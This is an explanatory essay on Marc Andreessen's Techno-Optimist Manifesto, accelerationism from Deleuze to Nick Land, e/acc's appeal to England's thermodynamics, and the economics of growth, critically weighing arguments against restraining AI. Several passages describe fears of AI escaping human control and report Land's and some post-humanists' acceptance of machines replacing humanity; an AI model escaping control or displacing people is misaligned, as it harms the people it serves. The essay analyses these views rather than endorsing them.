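# Accelerationism and techno-optimism: the case against restraining AI, and the claim that restraint is the enemy

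## The manifesto and the dispute it belongs to

Techno-optimism is the view that technology is the main source of human welfare and that more of it, sooner, is usually better. Accelerationism is a family of views, left-wing, right-wing and libertarian, that the joint development of capitalism and technology should be sped up rather than restrained. In the current dispute about artificial intelligence, techno-optimists and accelerationists hold that AI will make people richer and healthier and that slowing it does serious harm. Their opponents want various kinds of restraint, for quite different reasons. The best-known statement of the case against restraint is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the American investor Marc Andreessen posted on 16 October 2023.

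Events in the months before the manifesto partly explain its heated tone. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, used an open letter to ask laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. On 30 May several hundred researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Andreessen published his first long essay on AI a week later.

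### Andreessen and his firm

Andreessen helped write Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, at the University of Illinois. He then co-founded Netscape, which AOL bought for $4.2 billion, according to *Marc Andreessen*, his profile page at Andreessen Horowitz. He and Ben Horowitz founded that firm, also called a16z, in 2009. It is a venture capital firm, which uses outside investors' money to buy shares in young companies and profits when a few of them grow very large. Andreessen also sits on Meta's board and writes essays. Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* describes him as "a public intellectual of sorts" and groups his June 2023 essay with two earlier ones, "Why Software Is Eating the World" and "It's Time to Build".

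The firm backed Facebook, Instagram, Coinbase and Lyft, and in January 2026 it managed over $90 billion, as Sophia and Hu reported for Reuters. That month it raised another $15 billion. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) lists $6.75 billion for companies already growing fast, $1.7 billion each for applications and infrastructure, $700 million for biology and health care, and $1.18 billion for "American Dynamism", the firm's label for defence, manufacturing, energy and space. By the end of August the growth fund had reached $8.5 billion. George and Raghuram (2026), in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*, name the areas they expect to pay off, most of which involve AI: AI tools inside large companies, consumer AI, robotics, medicine, and new computing hardware to run it all. A separate $1.1 billion fund will invest in makers of chips, data centres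 and robots, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI*.

So Andreessen stands to gain a great deal if AI grows quickly, and to lose if governments hold it back. Critics raised this at once. Disconnect, a newsletter hostile to the industry, presented his enthusiasm for AI as a replacement for the firm's failed promotion of cryptocurrency. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the June essay line by line, noted that Andreessen questions the motives of people who are paid to warn about AI but never his own. The complaint about consistency is fair, but neither Andreessen's financial interest nor the salaries of safety researchers show whether their claims are true.

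### The June essay and the October manifesto

"Why AI Will Save the World", which Andreessen Horowitz published on its website on 6 June 2023, is a conventional argument of nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen contends that new technologies regularly set off moral panics and that AI has set off another. He borrows a distinction from American Prohibition between "Baptists", who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and "bootleggers", who wanted the ban because they sold alcohol illegally. He argues that the bootleggers often get what they want, and that in AI this would mean regulatory capture, where rules serve the firms they should govern.

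He then takes up five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, destroy jobs, produce crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four but accepts the fifth, which he would address with existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI. He also adds a danger of his own, that China will dominate AI and the West will not.

His treatment of extinction matters most for what follows, because the manifesto offers no other argument on the subject. He writes that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it has no goals because it is not alive. He adds that those who fear it offer no testable hypothesis and behave like an apocalyptic cult. Jacobs, who sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, still complained that Andreessen "just called names". This is slightly unfair, since the point about life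 and goals is an argument, though a weak one. A chess program is not alive either, yet its moves reliably lead to checkmate. The case for fearing AI requires only goals in this limited sense, in a system that is far more capable and can act on far more than a chessboard.

The essay closes by proposing that large companies and start-ups build as fast as they can, that open-source developers face no regulatory barriers, and that governments work with the private sector to defend against misuse and secure Western dominance. Andreessen welcomes government as a partner, and probably as a customer, but objects to it acting as a gatekeeper.

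The October text, by contrast, is written like a creed. It has fifteen headed parts, consists mostly of one-sentence paragraphs, and uses the words "We believe" more than a hundred times. "We believe everything good is downstream of growth" is typical in length and confidence. The part headed "The Enemy" lists the ideas and institutions that Andreessen opposes. Another passage paraphrases, without naming it, the 1909 Futurist manifesto by the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, replacing poetry with technology. The text ends, "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations", with a list of 56 "patron saints" whose work, Andreessen says, will turn the reader into a techno-optimist. The list includes Adam Smith, Ada Lovelace, Marinetti, Andy Warhol, the philosopher Nick Land, several economists, two pseudonymous accounts from the online movement e/acc, and John Galt, a character in a novel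 by Ayn Rand.

The manifesto supports its sentence about growth only with names, not with a study, and the people named do not all hold the same views. William Nordhaus, one of the 56, won a Nobel prize for work on the economics of climate change and has argued for decades that governments should tax carbon emissions. Soon after the manifesto appeared, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) defended it in a podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, which the firm released again on 1 January 2026.

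### The argument in six premises

The following reconstruction of Andreessen's argument draws mostly on the manifesto, with the June essay filling gaps. He does not number his claims or set them out as a proof.

1. Growth is good, and technology is its only lasting source. Andreessen counts three sources of growth: more people, more use of natural resources, and better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources have limits, so only technology can carry growth on indefinitely.
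2. Markets steer technology better than governments do. The relevant knowledge lies scattered among buyers and sellers. Prices bring it together, and a central planner cannot.
3. AI is the most powerful technology of this kind and will save lives. He calls it a "universal problem solver" and lists car crashes and pandemics among the causes of death that it can fix.
4. So slowing AI costs lives.
5. The principle that people use to justify slowing is unsound. He means the precautionary principle, a family of rules on which lack of proof of harm is no reason to put off protective action. He thinks it would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire.
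6. So the ideas behind restraint are an enemy. He aims this at ideas and says expressly that his enemies are not bad people.

Premises 4 and 6 each begin with "so", but neither follows without a further assumption. If AI will save lives, delaying it will cause some deaths. To conclude that delay will cause more deaths than it prevents, one must also assume that AI built at full speed will not kill more people than the delay would. The manifesto doesn't defend that assumption. The June essay does, by claiming that something that isn't alive cannot want to harm anyone and by proposing to use AI against criminals and terrorists. The last step also needs support, because a person can be wrong about the safety of a drug, and cause deaths by being wrong, without holding ideas that anyone needs to defeat as an enemy.

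The two texts are also in tension. In June Andreessen wrote that AI will be everywhere, like air, and that only totalitarian oppression could stop its spread. If restraint is that futile, it is hard to see how it could also cause many deaths. He could answer that rules bind hospitals and law-abiding companies but nobody else, so a country that restrains AI loses the benefits and keeps the dangers. But this depends on how particular rules work in practice, which general remarks about progress cannot settle.

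### Four terms

Productivity is how much people produce with a given amount of labour and capital. If four bakers with one oven make 400 loaves a day, and a better oven at the same price lets them make 500, their productivity has risen by a quarter. If the owner instead hires four more bakers and buys a second oven of the old kind, output doubles but productivity doesn't change. Andreessen describes productivity growth as producing more "with fewer inputs, fewer raw materials", which is a little too narrow, because the bakers with the better oven made more bread without using less of anything.

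An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. For example, a coal-fired power station sells electricity to willing customers, and its soot settles on a town downwind. Because neither the station nor its customers pay for the soot, electricity is too cheap and there is more soot than there would be if they did. Vaccination has a beneficial externality, since it also protects the neighbours. The manifesto describes a market as a willing buyer and a willing seller who both gain, and leaves out third parties such as the town.

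An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. One example is an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs. A pandemic that killed one person in a hundred would be horrific, but the survivors could rebuild and prepare better for the next one. An existential disaster would remove that chance to learn, which is why some people who are happy to let other technologies develop by trial and error want to treat AI differently.

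Regulation takes several forms. Licensing requires people to get permission before they act, as doctors must before they practise. A testing rule requires a maker to show that a product passes some trial before selling it, as drug companies must. A disclosure rule requires the maker only to publish facts, such as the ingredients on a packet of biscuits. Under liability, the maker needs no permission but pays afterwards if the product injures someone, as a carmaker may when brakes fail. A moratorium stops an activity for a time, as the six-month pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023 would have done. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", but how far this objection applies to a proposal depends on which of these instruments it contains, since a moratorium is a delay by definition and a disclosure rule may cause almost no delay. He does not oppose all law,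 and in June he was content to ban new harmful uses of AI as people discover them.

### Three kinds of opponent

In the section on enemies, Andreessen describes "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "de-growth" as parts of a single campaign against technology and life. The people who promote these ideas have little in common, and some of them strongly dislike one another.

Degrowth advocates want rich countries to produce and consume less because they believe the natural world cannot bear continued expansion. They might favour fewer flights and a shorter working week. They reject the first premise, that growth is good. Most of them see AI as a side issue that matters mainly because of the electricity it uses.

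People worried about AI catastrophe fear that systems more capable than humans will escape human control, or that such systems will let a small group kill enormous numbers of people. Many of them are techno-optimists about everything else. The laboratory heads who signed the statement of May 2023 were building the technology they warned about, and Andreessen concedes in the June essay that some of the worriers are "actual innovators of the technology". They can grant that growth is good and that AI will cure diseases, but they dispute the inference that slowing AI must therefore cause more deaths than it prevents. They usually ask for testing, licensing or a moratorium, limited to the most capable systems.

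Another group worries about present harms: a biased program that rejects job applicants, fabricated news, surveillance, and the use of artists' work without payment. VentureBeat singled out "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as the startling entries on the manifesto's list of enemies. Both are names of working teams inside technology companies. This group's complaint is mostly about externalities, for which disclosure and liability are natural remedies. Some in the group regard talk of extinction as a distraction that is convenient for the companies.

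In the June essay, Andreessen discussed killer AI and social harm under separate headings and remarked that the people worried about extinction resented the newer concern with social harm. But he sometimes conflated the two, treating work on "AI alignment" as a continuation of the fight over speech on social media. Jacobs objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe, does not campaign for speech codes. Andreessen's October manifesto dropped the separate headings. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, acknowledged that absolute opponents exist, citing Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who sees no positive use for generative AI, but objected that Andreessen lumps together every position between hers and his own. This weakens Andreessen's argument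 considerably, because even a good refutation of degrowth gives no reason to think that AI is safe.

Among the early replies, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel responded to the June essay by addressing the danger of AI itself. After the manifesto appeared, the columnist Ezra Klein described its politics as reactionary, and the political scientist Dave Karpf saw it as a return to the technological optimism of the 1990s. The economics writer Noah Smith shared much of the optimism but gave government a larger role, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up some technologies ahead of others.

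## What accelerationism is, and the argument from physics

Andreessen's manifesto takes one of its central images, the "techno-capital machine", from Nick Land, an English philosopher with a much darker view of that machine. Two of the manifesto's other "patron saints" belong to e/acc, short for effective accelerationism, whose supporters claim it has a basis in physics. Land's philosophy and e/acc are both called accelerationism, a term that covers several positions taken since the 1970s, some of them directly opposed to each other.

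### From Paris to Silicon Valley

The name "accelerationism" goes back to a passage in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They held that capitalism dissolves the customs that once fixed what people ate, whom they married and what work they did, and then ties people down again by turning everything into goods for sale. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether revolutionaries might do better to go further in the market's direction and, in words they credited to Nietzsche, "accelerate the process". They offered this as speculation, without a programme.

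Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998, kept the idea of acceleration but dropped the revolution against capitalism. With the theorist Sadie Plant he founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, whose members mixed French philosophy with science fiction and dance music. Land saw capital as an autonomous intelligence that uses human labour and desires to build better machines, until artificial intelligence surpasses and eliminates humanity, an outcome he welcomed. After a breakdown in the early 2000s he moved to Shanghai and became a writer of the anti-democratic right, arguing that democracy and equality only delay this process and that chief executives should run states.

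The British critical theorist Benjamin Noys, an opponent of accelerationism, gave it its name in 2010. He took the word from a 1967 novel by Roger Zelazny and applied it to Deleuze, Guattari and other French writers of their time, who hoped that intensifying the forces of capitalism would bring it down. Noys thought this meant "the worse, the better". Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek adopted the label for a left-wing manifesto in 2013. They argued that capitalism had stagnated and was holding technology back, and that the left should take over capitalism's machinery, plan its use and automate as much work as possible. White supremacists who want violence to hasten the collapse of society also call themselves accelerationists, but this use of the word is unrelated to the dispute about AI.

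e/acc began in May 2022 with a newsletter by four pseudonymous authors. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has put much of its effort into the dangers of AI. The best known of the four, "Beff Jezos", turned out in December 2023 to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, a company that Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* describes as building physics-based hardware for generative AI. So he too has money riding on the outcome. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he admits that the first announcement was partly a joke, and it was never very clear what the movement wanted. Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their online profiles all the same. A forum post, *The slow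 death of the accelerationist* (2026), argues that the movement is now mostly dead. Its argument from physics is not, since Verdon was still presenting it in the summer of 2026.

### Land's machine and Andreessen's

Like Land, Andreessen describes markets and technology as one self-reinforcing process in which companies sell new products, the profits pay for research, and the research leads to more products. But he reverses the relation between this process and human beings, insisting in his manifesto that the techno-capital machine "works for us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is.

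This is a substantial amendment. Land calls capital autonomous because it selects whatever makes more capital, whether or not anybody is better off. Andreessen needs a reason for the opposite claim, and the only one in the manifesto is that markets consist of willing buyers and sellers. That is a decent reason as long as humans do most of the buying and their work is worth paying for. It gets weaker as machines do more of the work and make more of the decisions, which both men expect to happen. If people can direct the machine, they can presumably also slow parts of it down, and Andreessen has to explain why they shouldn't. If they can't, he has no grounds for assuring them that it will keep working for them. Land's position is more consistent because he never offers that assurance, though few people would want to live under the system he describes.

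### The e/acc argument

The physics appears in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points on the Beff Jezos newsletter. It uses two terms from thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. Free energy is energy that can do work, such as the energy in sunlight or petrol. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer can see. It rises when free energy spreads out as waste heat, a process physicists call "dissipation".

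The argument begins with a theory about the origin of life. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter under a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb that energy well, a process he calls dissipative adaptation. The *Notes* extend this into a law about the future, under which the universe "exponentially favors" outcomes where matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. They treat evolution as a special case of the law, because things that copy themselves use energy faster, and intelligence as another, because a creature that can spot patterns finds more energy to use.

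They then apply the argument to society. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people, which compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to whichever of them are useful to civilisation, and so it is a form of intelligence. It adapts well only if competition has a lot of variety to work on, and regulation reduces variety. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the whole process, and that it doesn't matter much whether the resulting minds are biological. Verdon puts the same thought in religious terms in his most quoted line, which Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reprints. He contrasts those who build an artificial god in the human image with e/acc, which builds a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us".

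### England's inequality

The equation behind this comes from England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*. The laws of motion for molecules work equally well forwards and backwards, yet nobody has ever seen two bacteria merge into one and turn the surplus back into sugar. England wanted to know how much heat a process must give off in order to be that hard to reverse. For something that copies itself, his answer is

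Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ)

Q is the average heat released into the surroundings when a replicator makes one copy of itself. T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, so Q/kT is a pure number. ΔS is the change in the entropy of the replicator and its ingredients, measured in units of k, and is negative if copying leaves them more orderly. The left side is therefore the total entropy that making one copy produces. On the right, g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, δ is the rate at which a copy reverts to exactly the ingredients it came from, and ln is the natural logarithm.

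The derivation starts from a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. For any detailed sequence of molecular movements in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature, the probability of the sequence divided by the probability of its reverse is e raised to the power Q/kT, where Q is the heat released. So the more heat a process releases, the less likely it is to run in reverse. England averaged this over all the microscopic routes from "one replicator" to "two replicators". The result is an inequality because the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average. Over a very short time, the chance of copying is g times that time and the chance of the reverse is δ times that time, so their ratio is g/δ.

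England's preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), applies this to a strand of RNA that can double its numbers in an hour and takes about four years to break down. The minimum heat is about 7 kilocalories per mole, and the real reaction gives off about 10. DNA lasts some 30 million years, so copying it at the same speed by the same reaction would require at least 16. The reaction cannot supply that much, so DNA could not have copied itself this way. This result bears on the old suspicion that life began with RNA.

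England describes the formula as "a precise statement of the Second Law of Thermodynamics", the law that total entropy doesn't fall. The formula gives the least heat that a process of a given speed and durability must release. It contains no term for what the universe prefers, and it does not make high dissipation any more probable than low. Similarly, if every car needed at least two gallons of petrol to cover a hundred miles, it would not follow that cars that burn ten were becoming more common.

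An accelerationist can rearrange the inequality to give a limit on how fast a replicator can grow. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's basic relation by another route and found the physics credible. One consequence, in Ruelle's summary, is that a replicator that dissipates more heat "has the potential to grow faster". This is the most favourable reading available to e/acc, but dissipating more heat only raises the limit on growth and does not by itself make the replicator grow faster.

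Even this reading may be too generous. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts England's general method but argues that it cannot connect the growth and death rates of real populations. A replicator acts as a catalyst for making another, and a catalyst speeds up a reaction and its reverse in the same proportion. If copies also broke down into their original ingredients unaided, at a steady rate faster than the catalysed reversal, thermodynamics would require the ingredients to assemble unaided faster than the replicator could copy itself. It would then hardly be a replicator. Real organisms instead die by breaking down into waste products. This makes death a separate process from copying, and no general law links its rate to the heat that copying gives off.

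Kolchinsky puts the death rate into the formula anyway. *E. coli* bacteria die at a rate of about five in ten thousand per generation, which gives a minimum entropy production of 7.6 units. Making one bacterium actually produces about 330 billion. The lower limit is true, but it is tens of billions of times below the real figure, so it is almost useless for understanding bacteria and no use at all for understanding the growth of companies.

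### From a driven system to the universe

e/acc relies less on this inequality than on England's later idea of dissipative adaptation. Imagine a heap of particles that some outside force keeps shaking. Now and then a cluster happens to have the right shape to absorb a large jolt, and the jolt pushes it into a new shape. If the energy then leaks away as heat, there is nothing left to push the cluster back. Changes that dissipate energy are therefore harder to undo, and over time they may accumulate.

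*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), the paper by England and his colleagues that e/acc cites, offers this as a "general hypothesis" in need of test cases. The mathematics compares two possible outcomes from the same starting point. Which is more likely depends on several things besides dissipation, including which has lower energy and which is easier to reach. The path that dissipates more is the more likely one only if these other things are equal, and nobody knows how to calculate whether they are equal in a complicated system.

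Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, is sympathetic to England but reports two problems. First, the equation shows that a path which absorbs work is more likely than the same path in reverse, but not that it is more likely than a completely different path. Second, when England and two colleagues simulated a toy chemical system, it changed irreversibly after absorbing a lot of energy, but ended up in states that were worse at absorbing energy than the earlier ones. England himself had warned in 2015 that the most likely result of driving a system hard is sometimes "a pile of broken shards", in a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on the LessWrong essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*.

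That essay is the most thorough test of the e/acc physics. England's equations apply to a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings and receives energy from an outside force, such as a pond in sunlight. They do not apply to the universe as a whole, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside it is supplying energy. Even where the equations do apply, life is not especially good at dissipation. Dark soil turns sunlight into heat about as well as a tree does. Mercury, which is smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, receives roughly as much sunlight in total and turns it into heat without any life.

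At the largest scale the idea becomes absurd. Black holes hold most of the entropy of the matter in the universe. Suppose a civilisation used the entire energy output of the Milky Way, and once stopped two black holes from merging to protect an inhabited planet. That one act would prevent more entropy than the civilisation could produce in several times the present age of the universe. If the universe had a will to increase entropy, following it would mean throwing things into black holes.

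A reader objected that the essay picks unfavourable examples, and that one could perhaps draw boundaries around many other regions where dissipation does favour complex structures. This is probably true, and the essay's author concedes that life might maximise entropy production on a planet, within limits. But e/acc needs a tendency general enough to predict what civilisation will do, and nothing in England's work supplies one.

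### Variety and Fisher's theorem

The *Notes* support the claim about variety with what Ronald Fisher, a founder of mathematical genetics, called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In their version, average fitness in any collection of organisms rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, so maintaining variance keeps a society adaptable. The theorem is real, but the *Notes* leave out its conditions. Fitness means the number of surviving offspring, and only the variance that parents reliably pass on to their offspring counts. The theorem also covers only the change that natural selection causes while the environment stays the same, so it leaves out new mutations, changes in the weather and the arrival of stronger competitors.

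In a population of bacteria that copy themselves exactly, suppose half leave one descendant each and the other half leave three. Average fitness is 2, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is 1. In this simple case, the rise in average fitness over one generation equals the variance divided by the average, or 1/2. Counting the descendants gives the same result, since three-quarters of the next generation are of the faster type and average fitness is 2.5. Selection reduces the variation it depends on, so the variance is now 0.75 and the next rise is only 0.3, to 2.8.

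Changing the example shows why the conditions matter. If the faster half did better only because they landed on richer food, the variance would still be 1, but their descendants would inherit no advantage and average fitness would not improve. If the food supply worsened so that every bacterium left one descendant fewer, average fitness in the second generation would be 1.5 instead of 2.5, even though selection had worked just as Fisher described.

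A more awkward comparison for e/acc is a second population in which every bacterium leaves three descendants. Its variance is zero, so by Fisher's theorem selection brings no improvement, yet it is better off than the mixed population at every stage. The mixed population improves quickly because half of it started out worse. Variance is therefore worth having when nobody knows in advance which type is best, or when conditions may change, but not for its own sake. This is a sound argument for letting many companies try many things, and it doesn't depend on Fisher's theorem. It is close to Andreessen's premise about scattered knowledge, which goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek.

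The appeal to variety needs failures to stay small. If ten companies write accounting software in ten different ways and nine do it badly, customers move to the tenth and nothing terrible has happened. If ten laboratories alter a dangerous virus in ten different ways, one escape can kill people who never dealt with any of them. Selection can't improve a population that a single failure has wiped out, and here extra variety mostly means extra chances of the fatal mistake. People who worry about existential risk think advanced AI may be like the viruses. The *Notes* assume, without giving a reason, that it is like the software, and the appeal to variety works only if that is true.

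### Intelligence without people

The claim that capitalism is a form of intelligence is easier to accept. A market can find a cheaper way to make steel without anyone planning it. But a system can be very good at solving problems other than the ones we want solved. The *Notes* use "utility" for the energy an organism extracts from its surroundings, for whatever is useful to civilisation, and for what markets discover, as though they were the same. The coal-fired power station has utility in the first and third senses, but whether it is useful to civilisation depends on how much weight one gives to the neighbours who live with its soot.

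Some supporters of e/acc, Verdon among them, call themselves post-humanists and expect intelligence to move into machines in order to spread to the stars. Part of this view is respectable, since many philosophers think that a conscious mind made of silicon would matter as much as one made of cells. The *Notes* compare the preference for human bodies with the belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. But someone can think that a machine could matter and still care whether it replaces the people who already exist. The *Notes* also argue that if every species had feared its successors and blocked them, humans would never have evolved. That is true, and humans can be glad it didn't happen, but a species that resisted its own extinction would not have been making a mistake.

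If the successors were not conscious, the process could end in a busy, expanding civilisation with nobody in it to enjoy anything. The *Notes* dismiss the possibility of such "zombie" intelligences, which would act cleverly and feel nothing, on the grounds that conscious minds would outcompete them. They give no evidence for this, and bacteria thrive without any sign of an inner life.

This part of e/acc is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's best argument, that more people will die if AI is slowed. Someone with no particular allegiance to biological life can't rely on that argument much, because the lives at stake are all biological. One can defend acceleration for the sake of human lives or for the sake of intelligence in general, but the two aims conflict in the case that AI's critics fear, where a more capable intelligence flourishes and human beings don't.

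### From what happens to what ought to happen

Even if the physics were right and the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, it would not follow that anyone should help. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second follow from the first. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* raises the same objection, noting that nature had a strong tendency to kill infants and that people were right to resist it. A reader's comment beneath the *Notes* offers a similar example, a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the soil.

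The best reply is that e/acc doesn't need to derive a duty from physics. The *Notes* also make a more modest argument, that if we want life and intelligence to last, we should find new sources of energy and new physical forms for minds, because most free energy lies beyond the Earth. This is a claim about means to an end, so Hume's objection doesn't apply to it, and most of e/acc's opponents share the end. But physics alone no longer establishes the conclusion, because someone who wants intelligence to last will also want to know whether building AI as fast as possible makes that more or less likely. People who want a slower pace are asking the same question, and England's inequality doesn't help either side answer it.

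Nobody needs to campaign for acceleration if it is bound to happen. If it isn't, people have a choice, and accelerationists can't use inevitability as an argument for their side. Marxists faced the same puzzle about the revolution, and accelerationists can borrow their answer, that the outcome may be fixed while people can still affect how soon it comes. Marx, for example, said in 1848 that he favoured free trade because it "hastens the social revolution". This answer gives an accelerationist movement a purpose, but it also concedes that human decisions change the speed. Anyone who can change the speed of a dangerous process may have good reason to slow it, for instance to gain time for safety work.

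A tougher version of the reply is that groups that hold back will lose to groups that don't, so a preference for restraint will die out along with the people who hold it. This is a serious warning against acting alone, and it is why most proposals for restraint try to bind all the leading developers at once. But it fails to justify the values that win, since conquerors have often outlasted peaceful neighbours without having the better moral case.

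Verdon has continued to make the argument in 2026. In July he gave a long interview to the physicist Steve Hsu, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, which spends more than twenty minutes on the physics and begins with "hyperstition", Land's word for an idea that helps to make itself true. Hyperstition suggests a better answer to the dilemma than fate does. On this view, if enough people expect a good future from AI, they will build one, and if enough expect disaster, they may cause it, so optimism is worth campaigning for even though nothing is inevitable. This is partly right, because investors and engineers do act on their expectations. But many warnings help to prevent what they predict. If an engineer predicts that a bridge will collapse, the city may repair it and prevent the collapse.

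In March 2026 Verdon also debated Vitalik Buterin, who wants to speed up defensive and decentralized technologies first. The episode's description, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, sums up e/acc as "go faster, progress is the only path forward". The discussion, which the firm reposted as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), covered thermodynamics and the danger that a few institutions will control the most powerful systems. Reason had earlier asked Verdon about a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the constitutional right to bear arms. A person can fear such a concentration of power without accepting any claim about the will of the universe, so this fear is a much stronger ground for opposing restrictions on AI than the argument from physics. Its strength depends on whether a given restriction shuts out small developers, and on whether wide access to a dangerous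 system is safer than narrow access.

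## Is growth a moral good, and has it stalled?

Andreessen's first premise combines two claims, that growth is good and that technology is its only lasting source. In his manifesto he also complains about present stagnation, listing it first in a long run of sentences that begin "Our enemy is". The claim about technology is the easiest of these to check, because economists have a standard method for working out where growth comes from.

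### Growth accounting

Robert Solow introduced the method in 1957. It splits the growth of output into a part that comes from more labour, a part that comes from more capital (machines, buildings, software) and a remainder:

output growth = a × capital growth + (1 − a) × labour growth + remainder

Here a is capital's share of the cost of production. Economists call the remainder total factor productivity growth and often attribute it to technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives the 2025 figures for American private business outside farming. Capital grew by 2.7 percent, and labour, adjusted for age, sex and education, by 1.1 percent. With a at about three-eighths, their weighted growth was 1.7 percent. Output grew by 2.6 percent, and the remainder was 0.8 percentage points rather than 0.9 because of rounding.

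The remainder is an imperfect measure of technology because it contains everything the other two terms miss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms among its causes. In a recession, the remainder can fall because machines stand idle, even if technology has not declined.

News reports usually give a different figure, labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. If the four bakers get a second oven of the old kind and bake 500 loaves instead of 400, their labour productivity rises by a quarter, though nobody has invented anything. American labour productivity rose by 2.2 percent in 2025, and more of that came from extra capital per hour than from the remainder.

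Over long periods Andreessen's claim about technology holds up well. Solow attributed about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949 to the remainder, the part that added capital doesn't explain. Diminishing returns are a theoretical reason to expect this. A third oven is worth less to four bakers than the second was, and a tenth is worth nothing, so a country can't keep getting richer just by accumulating more of the same equipment. Better methods don't have this limit, since a second bakery can use the same recipe without taking it from the first.

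Small differences in growth rates matter a great deal because growth compounds. Over a century, an income of $50,000 grows to about $135,000 at 1 percent a year and to about $362,000 at 2 percent. According to the economist Tyler Cowen, if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans.

### The moral case

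Cowen builds a moral argument on this arithmetic in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He defines wealth broadly, to include leisure and a clean environment. Fewer children die in richer societies, and people there generally have more of whatever they value. He also holds that living in 2150 doesn't make a person's welfare matter less. If both points are right, a lasting increase in the growth rate will eventually outweigh almost any one-off benefit. Some disagreements over how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss also become less pressing, because if one path makes nearly everyone several times richer, most ways of weighing will favour it. Cowen concludes that societies should maximise sustainable growth, provided they respect basic human rights.

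The word "sustainable" matters because an economy that collapses stops compounding. Cowen treats the stability of civilisation as a goal alongside growth. Anyone who accepts his reasoning must therefore give enormous weight to even a small chance that AI destroys civilisation, because the future people who make growth so valuable would never exist. So the best moral argument for growth leaves open whether AI developers should hurry.

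In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman argues that growth affects politics because people judge their position by comparing it with their own past and with their neighbours' lives. When living standards rise, the comparison with the past is pleasant, and people mind less if others catch up with them. When living standards stall, people have only the comparison with their neighbours, and they become less generous to immigrants, minorities and the poor. Friedman finds this pattern in the histories of several Western countries, though he admits that America in the 1930s is a large exception, because the Depression produced the New Deal.

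That exception shows that the pattern is at most a tendency. Friedman's mechanism also requires most people's living standards to rise, so growth that goes mainly to a few owners would not have the same effect. And he concludes that governments should promote growth, which Andreessen would hardly welcome. Friedman argues that the tolerance growth encourages is a beneficial externality because nobody who builds a factory gets paid for it, so markets will produce too little growth by themselves.

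### Income and satisfaction

The best-known evidence against the moral case comes from Richard Easterlin, who pointed out in 1974 that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. About a third of Americans called themselves very happy in the early 1970s, and the share was no higher in the late 2010s, although output per person had more than doubled. Easterlin's explanation was that people care about their income relative to other people's, which doesn't improve when everyone's income rises together.

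Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, that satisfaction tends to rise as countries grow, and that there is no income beyond which the relationship stops. Researchers had a similar dispute about individuals. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit, and when he and Kahneman reanalysed the data together in 2023, they found that happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth or so.

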